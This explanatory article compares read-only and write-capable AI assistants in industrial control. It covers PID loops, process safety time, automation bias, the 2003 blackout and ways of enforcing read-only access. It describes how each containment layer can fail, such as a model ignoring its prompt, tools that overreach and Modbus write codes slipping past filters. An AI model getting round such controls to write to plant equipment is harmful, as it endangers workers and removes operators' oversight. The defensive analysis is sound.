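# Read-only and write-capable AI assistants in industrial plants: how each fails and how a plant recovers

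## How an industrial process is controlled, and what reading and writing mean

Refineries, power stations, waterworks and chemical plants run on operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Most of it has worked without modern AI for decades, but companies and researchers are now adding AI tools. A read-only assistant receives plant data and informs the people on shift but has no technical path for changing the plant. A write-capable assistant has such a path, whether or not a person must approve each change. The two kinds fail in different ways, and understanding why requires knowing what an assistant can read from and write to in a plant.

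### The control loop

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop, in which a sensor, a controller and an actuator together hold a measured value at its target, the setpoint. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the cycle in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. The sensor measures a physical property and sends the result to the controller. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, computes a correction and sends it to the actuator, which may be a valve, a switch or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats, within milliseconds in a fast loop and over minutes in a slow one. Engineers also nest loops, so that a value from one loop determines the setpoint of another.

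Take an invented vessel: a tank of liquid with a thermometer, a controller and an electric heater, which normally runs at 80 °C. The usual controller for such a job is a PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that it adds together:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here u(t) is the output at time t, the heater power in per cent, and e(t) is the error, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. The three K's are gains, fixed numbers that an engineer chooses when tuning the loop.

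Suppose the example vessel has cooled to 76 °C, so the error is 4 °C. The proportional term responds to the present error. With a gain of 5 per cent per degree, it contributes 20 per cent power. That term alone would leave the vessel slightly too cold permanently, because it supplies no power at zero error, while the vessel keeps losing heat to the room. The integral term supplies the missing power by adding up past error. If the error has accumulated to 40 degree-minutes and the gain is 0.5, it contributes another 20 per cent, and it keeps growing until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the vessel is already warming by half a degree a minute, the error is shrinking at that rate, and a gain of 4 takes off 2 per cent, which slows the approach and helps to prevent an overshoot. Together, the three terms set the heater to 38 per cent power.

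Only the temperature in this calculation comes from the physical world. The setpoint and the gains are numbers in the controller's memory, and anyone who can change them can change what the heater does. If an operator types 180 instead of 80 for the setpoint while the vessel is at its normal temperature, the error jumps to 100 °C and the proportional term alone comes to 500 per cent. The heater then goes to its maximum, although no component has failed and the controller's arithmetic is correct.

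### Displays, alarms and protection

Operators monitor the process on a human-machine interface, a set of screens that show measurements, equipment states and trends. They use the same screens to change setpoints and adjust controllers. A database called a historian stores past plant data. Engineers consult it after an upset, and most AI tools for industry learn from it.

An alarm alerts operators when a value crosses a limit, which is 100 °C on the hypothetical vessel. Acknowledging the alarm records that an operator has noticed it but does not fix the cause, so the vessel keeps warming. Unlike an alarm, an interlock acts automatically. It is a fixed rule in the control system that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition, such as preventing the heater from running while the tank is empty.

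A safety instrumented system backs these up. It uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the invented vessel, it has its own thermometer and switch, and it trips (cuts the heater's power) at 110 °C, below the 120 °C at which the vessel is damaged. The system is one protection layer, a safeguard that can stop an accident independently of the others. A relief valve is another.

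The degree of that independence is a design choice that varies between plants. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept the safety instrumented system physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection. Some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data, though the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. A write-capable assistant cannot reach a safety system over the network if that system has no connections, but if the safety system shares equipment with the control system, someone has to show that the assistant cannot reach it.

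### Process safety time

If the heater sticks fully on, the hypothetical vessel warms by 2 °C a minute. It reaches the alarm temperature of 100 °C after 10 minutes, the trip temperature of 110 °C after 15 and, if heating continues, the damage temperature of 120 °C after 20.

The 20 minutes are the vessel's process safety time. The term entered IEC 61511 with the second edition. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its basic control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. According to a note in the standard, this time is a property of the process only, so a louder alarm or a quicker trip does not lengthen it. A weaker heater or a larger volume of liquid would. A higher starting temperature would shorten it. If the vessel had been at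 90 °C when the heater stuck, damage would have followed in 15 minutes.

Not all of the 20 minutes may be available for acting, because no alarm sounds for the first 10. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refiners, splits process safety time at the trip point into the time to trip (15 minutes on the invented vessel) and the time available for the safety function to respond (the remaining 5). Within those 5 minutes the safety system must detect the temperature and cut the power, and the vessel must stop warming, which takes longer than opening a switch because the hot heater keeps giving off heat. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of equipment users, points out that the system has to manage this in the worst case. An operator who first learns of the trouble from the alarm has 5 minutes to notice, diagnose and act before the trip,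 and 10 before the damage.

### Where each part sits

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which dates from the 1990s. Level 0 contains the devices that touch the process, and levels 4 and 5 contain the company's business networks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies from five other countries used the model to chart where AI appears in industry in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The table follows that guidance and adds the invented vessel.

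| Level | Equipment | On the invented vessel | AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, heater | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and similar devices | The PID controller and its interlocks | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | Display and alarms | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
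| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Store of past temperatures | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and company IT | Production planning | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

The safety instrumented system's sensors and switches are field devices, and its logic does the work of a local controller but runs on separate equipment. The system therefore has no row of its own and is best pictured as a second, much shorter column beside the first.

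The levels also determine which computers may connect to each other. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer on the business network at level 4 cannot directly reach anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. To change a setpoint, an AI tool on an office server therefore needs a route through the levels in between, which the plant can refuse to provide.

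In the agencies' account, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the plant. Researchers have since used language models at lower levels. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) worked with an air-drying plant at a Korean energy research institute, where a server beside the equipment logs every point about every 15 seconds and also hosts a language-model assistant. In live runs, their agents changed the plant's setpoints. This is one test plant, run by the people who designed it, so it isn't evidence of common practice. It does show that keeping language models on the business network is a convention, not a technical requirement.

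### Reading and writing

Software represents a plant as a list of tags, which are named points such as a supply-air temperature or a setpoint. Most tags correspond to an address in a controller's memory. Joo and Kim's system has 42 tags. Reading a tag copies its stored number, while writing to it replaces that number with one the controller uses from its next cycle on. Reading doesn't change the process, but it does add load to the network. In a fictional planning example, CISA and its partners cap the bandwidth that an AI tool's data collection may use.

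Besides setpoints, software can write a controller's gains, its automatic or manual mode, the program it runs, and the limit at which an alarm sounds. Acknowledging an alarm is also a write. It changes the record of what people have noticed, which the next person to look at the screen will rely on, even though it moves no valve.

### Five degrees of authority

Automation researchers have long graded machines by how much authority they have. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Five levels are enough for an industrial plant: the AI informs, recommends, acts after approval, acts within limits, or changes control logic or protection.

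A read-only assistant answers questions about the state of the plant. In the part of their study that used replayed records, Joo and Kim gave language-model agents read-only tools and a snapshot of the plant's display, and asked them to interpret particular points. One was a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. Such points mislead people too. The agents avoided the most likely misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often when they were given a written description of the plant, its sensors and their known faults.

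An AI that recommends also proposes actions, but someone else carries them out. The agencies' guidance describes a predictive-maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and advises when to take equipment out of service. For a similar tool, meant to give 30 days' warning of a generator's failure, CISA and its partners say the main risk is replacing equipment too early. That costs money, but a maintenance team has weeks to question the advice.

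An AI that acts after approval prepares a change, and the system carries it out once a person accepts. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes EI2ROC, a prototype assistant for mine dispatchers that has this mode and two others. In one, the agent only suggests actions, and in the other, it automatically takes a bounded set of reversible actions authorised in advance. The mine can choose the mode for each agent and each class of situation, so the degree of authority depends on the settings of each installation, not on which product it uses. In the prototype, these settings also send safety-critical actions to a human. The independent layer of safety rules exists so far only in the reference design.

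An AI that acts within limits doesn't need approval for each change if the change stays within bounds people set beforehand. In Joo and Kim's live runs, a fixed safety layer checked every command from the agent before writing it. The checks included a list of permitted tags and a permitted range. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

At the last degree, the AI rewrites the controller's program or changes an alarm limit, an interlock or a trip. The evidence on this comes mostly from simulation. *PLCWorld*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, connects AI-written control programs to a simulated plant and counts safety violations separately from task success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical systems, reports that a frontier model succeeded on 82.7 per cent of the easy cases and 25.1 per cent of the hard ones. Anyone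 who accepts such a program for a running plant is relying on the test to have covered the situations the plant will face.

Published scales for AI agents differ in what they put at the top. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts with observing, then moves through recommending, acting after approval, and acting within set limits to delegating authority to other agents. In a plant, the top level should be changing logic or protection, because the limits on every lower level depend on that logic staying the same. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks agents by the range of work they can handle, from assisting with a single tool to coordinating several processes and evolving by themselves. A plant may use a system from the upper end of that scale but allow it only to provide information.

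The degree of authority an AI has also doesn't determine how bad its mistakes can be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes to a software repository a programmer can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. On the invented vessel, an operator can restore the old setpoint in a second, but the liquid takes much longer to cool, and a reaction that the heat has started may be irreversible. An AI that may trim the setpoint by half a degree without asking could well be safer than one that needs a tired supervisor's approval but may propose any change.

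The December 2025 guidance divides AI more coarsely, into passive and active systems. CISA and its partners advise that operators and engineers can feed recommendations from more passive systems into the plant's existing procedure for managing changes. They urge caution with active systems, those "directly influencing control", because problems can escalate before operators notice, and they advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Under this division, AI that informs or recommends is passive, and AI that acts within limits or changes logic is active. The guidance does not classify AI that acts after approval, but there is good reason to count it as write-capable, because it has a path to the controller, and a software fault or a careless setting can remove the approval step while leaving that path in place.

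### Predictive models, learned controllers and language-model agents

"AI" in a plant can mean three different kinds of software. One is a predictive model, which uses measurements to estimate something such as the remaining life of a bearing or the probability that a sensor has drifted. It has no effect on the process until a person or another program uses the estimate.

Like a PID controller, a learned controller takes in measurements and outputs an action each cycle. Its rule comes from training, often by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and keeps those that score well. A trained network is harder for an engineer to interpret than a PID controller's three gains because it may have thousands of parameters or more, none of which means anything by itself.

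A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as one that queries the historian and another that writes a setpoint. Because it works through text, it can use manuals and shift logs, which the other two cannot use, and it can explain a proposal in words, although the explanation can be fluent and false. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

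The boundary between the last two kinds is no longer firm. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used a language model as the controller on a laboratory rig with two heaters, where it had to hold an average temperature despite a persistent disturbance. A simulation tries each action the model proposes, and a validator checks the outcome and sends rejected actions back to the model with the reasons. If the model finds no valid action within a set number of attempts, a conservative fallback or a human operator takes over. The model performed about as well as PID control. This is a modest result, because the rig is small and PID is a one-line formula, and Vyas and Mercangöz call their investigation preliminary. The failures they report include lapses in following instructions and crude approximations of the physics.

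Any of the three can have either a read-only connection or one that allows writing. A bearing forecast becomes part of a control system once a program stops the machine whenever the forecast falls below a threshold. Even a powerful language model can only provide advice if it has no way to write to the controllers.

### Wrong advice and wrong commands

Suppose an assistant confuses the example vessel with another one and concludes that the setpoint should be 180 °C. If the assistant is read-only, it displays that conclusion on a screen but doesn't change the heater. The vessel overheats only if a person believes the assistant and enters the number. People do act on bad advice, especially from a tool that is usually right, but they may also catch the error first.

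If the assistant can write and needs no approval, it enters 180 into the controller, the heater turns fully on, and the 20 minutes begin. Unlike wrong advice, a wrong command does not need a person to carry it out, so someone or something has to stop it. A command guard (fixed software outside the AI model that accepts or refuses each command by set rules) can refuse the number, an operator can notice the temperature rising and restore the setpoint, or the safety instrumented system can cut the power at 110 °C.

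When a write needs approval, an operator must accept the value the AI has filled in before the AI can write it. This is less work than following the AI's advice, where the operator has to find the right screen and enter the value.

Advice can also do harm by persuading operators not to act. If the heater has stuck and a read-only assistant attributes the alarm to a faulty thermometer, an operator who believes it may leave the heater on. The trip at 110 °C is still in place, but the false diagnosis uses up the 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip, the only part of the process safety time in which the operator was likely to act.

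## How advice and approval requests can lead operators into error

The main danger in a read-only assistant's advice is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, reviews human-factors research on this bias and distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that an automated aid did not flag. Omissions are harder to guard against, because an operator can check a wrong statement on the screen but has no particular reason to look for a problem when no warning appears.

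### Wrong statements and missing ones

If an assistant recommends 180 °C for the hypothetical vessel, the error is easy to catch because the number is absurdly high. But if it recommended 88 °C when 80 °C was right, the change would look like ordinary fine-tuning, and an operator might enter it without checking.

Such a statement can come from hallucination, in which a language model produces something plausible but false, or from a model that repeats its data correctly. At the Korean air-drying plant, operators learned from an incident that a status flag can indicate normal operation while the drying unit is in an abnormal cycle. Joo and Kim use this lesson as an example of the plant-specific information an assistant needs. Without that information, a model could read the flag correctly and wrongly report that all is well.

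An assistant's advice can omit a fact even when it is in the plant's records. Joo and Kim's agents used lessons from past operation when the lessons were in the prompt or the description of the plant, but seldom when the agents had to find them in the operating journal with a search tool. A shift team that knows the assistant can search the journal may stop reading it, even though the assistant rarely looks there.

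Ordinary automation also hides faults. In slides on his research at Halden, a Norwegian centre for control-room studies, Skraaning (2024) lists cases in which automatic systems continue their own tasks without detecting a failure elsewhere in the process. If the insulation comes off the example vessel, the vessel loses more heat, so the controller raises the heater power and the temperature stays at 80 °C. An assistant that summarises the temperature will correctly report that it is normal. The fault shows only in the heater power, and an operator who reads the summary instead of the trends won't see it.

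### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented case of operators assuming that silence meant nothing was wrong did not involve AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran its part of the grid through an energy management system, the counterpart of a plant's control-room software. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

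Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an event. From then on, the operators received no alarms on their consoles or in the alarm log. They did not know this, because the system did not alert them when the alarm software failed. Most of the system's other functions still worked, including collecting valid measurements, letting the operators control the grid and sending accurate data to neighbouring organisations.

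The main server then failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved intact to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. With both down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on the computer-driven strip charts drew flat lines at the last valid value. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw from its diagnostics that every expected process was running. They did not check with the control room whether alarms were arriving again, and none were.

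Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The operators also received information by telephone. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had received no alarm and so saw no problem. From about 15:35, staff at two power stations called to report voltage spikes. The operators began to suspect a fault on someone else's system. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, one of them told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating.

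Meanwhile, the operators did not scan the live measurements by hand or calculate what losing another line would do. They did not disconnect customers to relieve the lines, and the company never declared an emergency. With working alarms, they would have had 36 minutes to act between the first and third line losses. According to the Task Force's modelling, disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the third line, but it would have prevented the later loss of a fourth, Sammis-Star, after which the failures spread across the region.

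NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. NERC was then responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Plenty of evidence supports its view. The technicians knew about the server failures and didn't tell the operators, who worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no simulator training for emergencies. But the failed alarm system also helps to explain why experienced people dismissed accurate phone calls, because they judged each call against their own screens, which looked normal.

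A read-only assistant could fail in the same way if it lost its connection to a group of sensors and went on displaying "no anomalies detected". The operator needs to be able to tell normal operation from missing data. To make this possible, the plant can show the time of the latest reading beside every summary. It can also regularly send a test event through the whole chain, with an independent alarm that sounds if the event does not reach the other end.

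### False warnings and fading skill

False warnings cause the opposite problem. CISA and its partners list alarm errors by AI among the risks for industrial plants because these errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid altogether.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings if the fault is rare. Suppose an AI checks the hypothetical vessel once a minute for early signs of heater failure and gives a false warning in 1 of every 500 checks. That is about three false warnings a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If the heater fails once a year, an operator who ignores every warning will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but will also ignore the one warning of a real failure. In their fictional example of a generator-monitoring tool,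 CISA and its partners accordingly require that false alarms be rare and that each alarm include context and point to something the operator can do.

Loss of skill takes longer to show. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who always receives a finished diagnosis gets little practice in making one, and nobody notices until the assistant is unavailable. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a measured rate of decline. FirstEnergy's operators had a related weakness at the time of the blackout, because they had learned on the job, mostly on normal days, and had never experienced a major disturbance. A plant that runs smoothly with an assistant's help offers even fewer chances to learn from trouble, so operators need to practice through deliberate manual operation or in a simulator.

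### Who follows wrong advice

Experiments confirm that people accept wrong suggestions from AI, but the strength of the effect varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

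Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found none also used experts and suitable tasks. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is tentative, because the studies are few and differ in more than motivation. If it is right, control-room operators should be less prone to the bias when the stakes are obvious,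 but they would have less protection during a long, quiet shift, when checking one more suggestion seems to bring no benefit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports that research has not established whether inexperience, mental load or trust consistently makes the bias worse, and that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. However, it cites a 2005 finding by Dreiseitl and Binder that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a decision-support system gave a different one. Revising is not always a mistake, because the system may be right, but the finding suggests that new operators are a weaker check on an assistant than veterans are.

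In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to either a language-model chat or a conventional dashboard and gave them three manufacturing decisions of increasing complexity. The chat reduced perceived workload and was faster on the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chat as the only basis for later decisions.

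These results come from managers working online with static data, not shift operators running a live process. Figliè and colleagues also measured how much people said they would rely on the system, not whether they followed wrong advice. The pattern still matters for control rooms, because operators would most want help during a complex fault. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining chat with a graphical overview and evidence that users can verify.

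### Where information turns into a decision

Whether an assistant informs or recommends may matter more to the operator than whether it is read-only or can also write to plant systems. Human-factors researchers divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or leaves less to the person at any stage.

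In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it functions, but makes performance worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, because a higher tree falls farther. The finding comes from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation (DOA) tested, ranked how well people did under each, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

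For routine work, the average tau was 0.51, so people usually did better with more automation. When the automation failed and they had to take over, the average was −0.34. In the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action, the gap was wider, with averages of 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. Tau reflects the order of the results but not the size of the differences, which the original studies rarely reported, so −0.90 does not mean that performance fell by 90 per cent. The averages of 0.68 and −0.90 come from at most six experiments, and the participants in 14 of the full set of 18 experiments were students.

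Read-only assistants can fall on either side of the boundary found in the meta-analysis. One that reports "The vessel is losing heat faster than usual" leaves the operator to decide what to do, while one that says "Set the heater to 45 per cent" has made the decision. Neither can write to the controller, so they would look equally safe on a network diagram. If the meta-analysis is right, an operator who receives finished instructions will be less ready to take over when the assistant fails than one who receives only information.

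In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the effect. In a separate response to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether experimental data can predict performance in complex systems at all, since they hold that such systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

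The nuclear experiment's participants and tasks are more relevant to a plant manager than those in the meta-analysis, but it is only one experiment. The meta-analysis covers many studies, though mostly of novices. Neither justifies a fixed rule about how much a read-only assistant may recommend, but together they are a good reason to test operators on a simulator, first with the assistant's recommendations on and then with them suddenly switched off.

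### What an approval request shows

Human approval is the usual safeguard once an assistant can write, because a person can reject a command before it reaches the process. How often people reject wrong commands depends partly on what the approval request shows them.

A request that reads "Change setpoint from 80 °C to 84 °C?" gives the operator almost nothing to judge it by. *Trusting the Tool* reports that adding explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A request is therefore more useful if it includes information the operator can check quickly, such as the last hour's temperature and heater power, the predicted effect of the change, and a reading from another instrument.

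Showing operators how the automation works also has limits. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped operators with automation of individual components, but a third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that took over the execution of procedures. They therefore advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. A language-model agent that carries out a ten-step start-up resembles procedural automation, and an operator asked to approve step six needs to know what the first five did.

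An approval screen should also make rejecting a request at least as easy as accepting it. Participants in the 2,784-person experiment were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, and requiring a written reason to reject when accepting takes one click adds that kind of effort.

### Time and routine

Approval also takes time, and there may be little of it. If the invented vessel's heater sticks on and the assistant asks for permission to act when the alarm sounds, the operator has to read the request, check it against the state of the plant and decide, all within the same 5 minutes needed for diagnosis. The plant must also choose what happens if nobody answers. Doing nothing is a sensible default when the assistant proposes saving energy, but it could be the wrong one when the assistant proposes cooling an overheating tank.

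Now suppose that the example vessel's assistant sends 40 requests in a 12-hour shift and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If N is the number of requests per shift, p the share that are harmful and c the share of harmful requests that the operator catches, then the expected number of harmful commands per shift is

$$H = N\,p\,(1-c)$$

In this invented example, a harmful command gets through about once in 25 shifts if nobody checks. An operator who catches 90 per cent of harmful commands reduces that to once in 250 shifts, and one who catches 20 per cent reduces it to about once in 31. The result depends heavily on c, the share of harmful commands the operator catches, which can't be determined from a procedure that states only "operator approval required".

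There is reason to expect c to fall with use. An operator who approves all 40 requests without looking will be right on most days. Spending three minutes to check each one properly would take two hours of the shift and usually turn up nothing. Quick approval is therefore a predictable response to the workload rather than laziness. The habit is likely to set in faster at some plants than others, so each plant would have to measure it.

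Laboratory work on chatbots suggests one way to test whether operators catch harmful requests. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured how far participants' finished work relied on plausible false statements deliberately added to a language model's answers. A plant could do the same on a simulator, mixing a few harmful requests with ordinary ones and counting how many the operators reject. It could also record how operators reached their decisions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict a correct response to an alarm, using a simulated formaldehyde plant and four forms of operator support.

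Sending fewer requests should also help. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation should help too, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. An operator might enter the setpoint they would choose before seeing the assistant's figure. That would be tiresome 40 times a shift, but reasonable for the few changes that are large or hard to reverse.

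### Does the person know anything the AI does not?

The best argument for human approval is that operators have information the assistant lacks. They may know that a technician replaced a valve this morning, hear a pump making an odd noise, or get a call from a neighboring plant. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, including human senses, vibration sensors and voltage readings. A person can also notice that a request makes no sense for reasons nobody thought to write into a rule.

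Approval adds much less when the operator sees only what the assistant saw. Suppose the thermometer on the invented vessel's controller has drifted and reads 15 °C too low. The controller holds the reading at 80 °C, so the liquid is at 95 °C. The assistant proposes a setpoint of 90 °C to speed up a batch. The request shows a steady reading of 80 °C and a moderate increase, and a careful operator approves it. The liquid then settles at 105 °C, above the alarm limit, but the alarm does not sound because it uses the same thermometer. If the heater now sticks fully on, the vessel reaches its damage temperature in 7.5 minutes instead of 20.

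The safety instrumented system's thermometer read 95 °C when the assistant made its proposal. An operator who checked the request against that reading would have found the fault before approving anything, whereas reading the request more carefully would not have revealed it.

Having independent information isn't enough either. FirstEnergy's operators received accurate reports from outside but discounted them because their own system showed nothing wrong. An approver therefore needs a second source, enough time to consult it and a rule for what to do when the sources conflict, such as refusing every change until someone has explained the difference. When the second source is another thermometer, fixed software can compare the readings on every request, a task a person may tire of. The approver's attention is better directed to the replaced valve and the noisy pump, which the software has no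 data on.

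## How an assistant is kept read-only, and how that fails

Suppliers and plants use "read-only" for very different arrangements. One assistant may have instructions not to write, while another has no connection that could carry a command. The most useful way to compare them is by what would have to fail before a write reached a controller.

| Measure | What would have to fail |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model ignores or misreads the instruction once |
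| Tool list without write functions | A listed tool can do more than its name suggests, or someone adds one that writes |
| Restricted account | The account has too many rights, or the assistant obtains another account |
| Network filter | A rule is too loose, or there is a route around the filter |
| Copy of the historian outside the control network | Someone or something gets from the copy back into the control network |
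| Hardware one-way link | Someone installs a second connection |

An assistant restrained only by its prompt still has a path to the controller, so it is write-capable even if its supplier calls it read-only. Language models usually follow instructions in a prompt, but Vyas and Mercangöz saw lapses on their two-heater rig, so a plant shouldn't depend on the prompt to prevent writes.

A tool list is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A language model produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls. If the only tools are "read a tag" and "search the journal", an attempt to write a setpoint returns an error. Tools that accept a broad range of inputs weaken this protection. A database tool that accepts any query will also accept one that deletes records, and a tool that runs code may be able to open its own connection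 to a controller.

### Reading and writing over the same connection

A connection meant for reading can often write as well. In Modbus, for example, an old and widely used industrial protocol, a controller keeps its adjustable values in holding registers, and the function code in each request determines what the controller does. *Modbus details*, part of the documentation for the Python library MinimalModbus, lists code 3 for reading holding registers, 6 for writing one and 16 for writing several.

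Suppose register 100 holds the invented vessel's setpoint in tenths of a degree. In hexadecimal, the core of a request to read it is 03 00 64 00 01, which means code 3, starting at register 100, for one register. The core of a request to set it to 180 °C is 06 00 64 07 08, which means code 6, register 100, value 1,800. Both requests go to the same port on the same controller, so a firewall that checks only addresses and ports will let both through.

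A filter that parses Modbus can check each request's function code and should allow only the read codes, 1 to 4. Blocking only the familiar write codes (5, 6, 15 and 16) would let through code 23, which reads and writes in a single request.

Traditional Modbus also has no way to verify who sent a request, so a controller generally carries out requests from any computer that can reach it. Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes a newer version, Modbus Security, in which the client and server authenticate each other with digital certificates. Where equipment supports only the traditional version, the plant has to rely mainly on the filter to keep the assistant read-only.

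OPC UA, a newer standard for industrial communication, lets a server set separate permissions for each data point and each user. On the hypothetical vessel, the assistant's account could read the temperature and the setpoint but change neither, while an operator's account on the same server could change the setpoint. The server would refuse the assistant's write even if the model, its tools and the network all let it through.

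These permissions work only if someone configures them. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) note in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that OPC UA is not secure by default, although Germany's Federal Office for Information Security found its security mechanisms sufficient. They add that per-user controls are available when a client connects to a server, but are harder to apply in OPC UA's other mode, where a server publishes data to many subscribers.

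On a mailing list for EPICS, a control system used at particle accelerators, a physicist proposed using permissions to control which variables machine-learning code may write, by user and workstation, and asked whether this was totally secure. Einstein-Curtis (2023), in *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, replied that he would not make access control the primary safeguard, because it lies outside the controller. He would rather build a controller that cannot output anything damaging, and use permissions to catch mistakes such as writing to the wrong variable. This is one engineer's opinion, and it concerns software that is meant to write. A restricted account is a much better fit for an assistant that should never write, though a single wrong setting can still give it write access.

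### Sending data out instead of letting the assistant in

An assistant that queries a controller needs a connection into the control network, even if it only reads. A push-based design removes that need because software inside the control network collects the measurements and sends them to a copy of the historian outside, which the assistant queries instead. If the assistant changes a number there, the copy is wrong but the controller is unaffected.

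In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer this design, or a brokered one in which an intermediary passes on the data, because neither gives the AI persistent access into the plant. For data that must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, intermediate stores where the plant can check what leaves. They do not specify whether hardware or software should enforce the one-way transfer.

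The agencies also suggest sending out only the features or summaries the AI needs. This limits what an intruder could steal, and the agencies warn that attackers can use a central store of plant data to plan more targeted damage. But it also limits what the assistant can detect. If the example vessel sends out only its temperature, the assistant cannot detect the lost insulation, which shows up in the heater power.

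Software that is meant only to send can still have a flaw or a wrong setting that lets traffic back in. A hardware one-way link, or data diode, physically prevents this, so no prompt, stolen password or software update can send a command back through it. In a common design, the plant's side has a light source and the other side has a light sensor, with nothing to carry a signal back. Carrasco Velilla designed a diode for a university factory around an optocoupler, a component that passes signals as light.

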